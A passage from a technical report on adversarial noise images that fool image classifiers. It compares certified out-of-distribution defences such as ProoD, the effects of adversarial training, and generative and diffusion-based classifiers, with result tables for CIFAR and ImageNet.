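and only the discriminator needs interval bounds. If d can't exceed 0.2 around some noise image, a ten-class system can't report more than 28% confidence there, even if the attacker controls the classifier completely.

The discriminator trains on equal numbers of genuine and unfamiliar images, so it tends to give genuine images a low d as well. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant to the discriminator's raw score. For CIFAR-10 they add 3, which multiplies the odds of "genuine" by about 20. This weakens the guarantee considerably. In the example, the limit on d rises from 0.2 to 0.83, and the limit on confidence rises from 28% to 85%.

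The table gives the results, in percent, for smoothed noise with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value. Restricted ImageNet contains nine groups of animals.

| Training data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, ProoD | AUROC, unaltered noise | AUROC, guaranteed | AUROC, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.01 | 94.99 | 99.9 | 38.2 | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.38 | 77.16 | 98.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
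| Restricted ImageNet | 96.34 | 97.25 | 98.6 | 52.7 | 53.5 |

Accuracy no longer drops, but most of the protection against computed noise is gone too. The attacks came within a point of the guarantee, so the low figures reflect what an attacker can do, not loose bounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacked noise image got higher confidence than a genuine picture in about 61% of pairs.

ProoD did better on unfamiliar photographs, where its guarantees on CIFAR-10 exceeded what ACET and ATOM achieved under attack. But its discriminator alone could barely tell unaltered smoothed noise from CIFAR-10 pictures, with an AUROC of 59.2%, and it usually rated the noise as more genuine than CIFAR-100 pictures. The discriminator had trained only on photographs, so adding smoothed noise to its training data might help.

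ProoD fixes the problem that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. Its discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and the ReLU outputs entering that layer can't be negative. As an image moves far from the origin, those outputs grow, the score falls without limit and d approaches zero, so every class's probability approaches 1/n. ACET only moves the problem farther from the origin. On CIFAR-10, it raised the typical multiplier needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3.

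### What lies outside a guarantee

A limit of 0.01 is about two and a half brightness levels. In the ten-class linear example, changing every pixel value by 0.01 in the direction that most favors the target raises its confidence from 10% to only 13.1%, so that undefended classifier would pass the certificate. It still accepts the attacker's image when the change is 0.143. Real networks can be much more sensitive. The AUROC of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on smoothed noise fell from 98.0% to 0.7% within the same limit. The guarantee is therefore useful, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can submit any image.

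Searches that change a few values by a large amount can also leave the certified region. SPOOF can set a single colour value on a black canvas to 0.5, which exceeds even the limit of 0.3 for MNIST. An attacker who starts from noise can also move outside the region. No guarantee of low confidence could cover all valid images, because genuine photographs are among them.

Each certificate is also calculated for a single image, so a new noise image needs its own, and the published figures are averages over a test set. The guarantee doesn't cover genuine pictures, so an attacker may still be able to alter one until the system rejects it. Meinke and colleagues concede that neither ProoD nor its competitors gave a useful limit on acceptance at a fixed threshold in their tests. GOOD's results on uniform noise are a favourable case, since uniform noise is much easier to separate from photographs than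 smoothed noise.

### Whether ordinary adversarial training helps

Adversarial training uses only altered versions of genuine pictures, so any effect on noise is a by-product. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about this effect. Salvatore and colleagues found that a search from noise has to move farther to fool a network with higher robust accuracy. Borji found that an adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy kept the attacker's label on 100% of images, as the undefended network did. Across the models in Borji's study, resistance to small changes was almost uncorrelated with resistance to the attack.

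Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and tried to change the label the network gave it, while Borji started from photographs and tried to alter them without changing their labels. In adversarial training, a network is trained to keep a photograph's label when the pixels change, so this training may even make Borji's task easier.

They also measured different things. Salvatore and colleagues recorded how far the search had to move, which can increase even if every search succeeds. Their searches nearly always succeeded, so counting successes would have shown almost no benefit from adversarial training. Borji fixed the minimum distance in advance and counted successes, so that test could not show whether a robust network forces the attacker to move farther. The two results are consistent if adversarial training makes the attacker change more of the image but rarely prevents the attack.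 That is useful when something limits the change, but an attacker submitting noise usually has no such limit.

The earlier comparison by Augustin and colleagues shows that robust accuracy is a poor predictor of how a network treats noise. Within a distance of 1, their adversarially trained network resisted computed noise far better than the ordinary one, with an AUROC of 62.0% against 9.4%. But on plain uniform noise, the released model scored only 46.1%, against 95.0% for the ordinary network. This means that when a noise image was paired with a genuine picture, the released model was usually more confident about the noise. Their own model had the same accuracy and nearly the same robust accuracy but scored 83.2%, which they credit to stronger augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures).

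### Classifiers that model how likely the input is

Schott and colleagues built a generative classifier, the kind that Nguyen and colleagues had proposed, with a separate model for each MNIST digit. A digit's score depends on how well the best version of that digit explains the image. To stop the softmax from turning ten poor scores into one confident label, they added a constant c to every term:

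pₖ = (exp(zₖ) + c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ) + nc)

In the report's opening three-class example, the photograph and the first noise image both got 93.6% for "cat". With c = 1, the photograph still gets 93.5%, while the noise image drops to 36.1%. An attacker can undo this on an ordinary network by raising the target's logit. Raising the logit is harder on a model where a high score requires a good explanation of the whole image. Searches from noise that fooled an adversarially trained network did not find static that one such model classified confidently. However, the test covered only handwritten digits, and the model has to search for the best version of every digit for each image it classifies.

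A classifier can learn how likely images are without its confidence reflecting that. JEM-0, in the last row of the CIFAR-10 table above, is trained so that its energy score measures how likely an image is. Its developers claimed that it does not confidently classify nonsensical images. Augustin and colleagues could not confirm this. In about 88% of pairs, even uniform noise got higher confidence than a genuine picture. However, they tested its softmax confidence, and its energy score might have separated the same images better.

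A much simpler model of the data can be enough for uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested CCU, a classifier that lowers its confidence when an image is improbable under a mixture of bell curves fitted to the training data. On CIFAR-10, CCU lost no accuracy and kept an AUROC of 100% on uniform noise, even when an attack changed the noise by up to 0.01. On CIFAR-100 photographs, the same attack reduced its AUROC to 23.3%. The mixture detects images that are very far from photographs, so an attacker would probably do better to start from smoother noise or a picture.

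Diffusion-based classifiers apply the generative idea to larger images. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to a picture, given a class or description. To classify a picture, the system adds noise to it, runs the model once for each class and chooses the class with the smallest prediction error. Suppose the errors for "cat" and "dog" are 1.0 and 1.2 on a photograph, and 9.0 and 9.2 on static. If the system calculates probabilities only from the gap between the errors, it gives the static the same confidence as the photograph. To give the static lower confidence, it would also have to check the size of the errors.

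Such a system also takes a lot of computation to run. With 1,000 classes and 100 samples of added noise for each, one picture requires 100,000 runs of the model. This makes the system hard to test, because a gradient search repeats those runs at every step.
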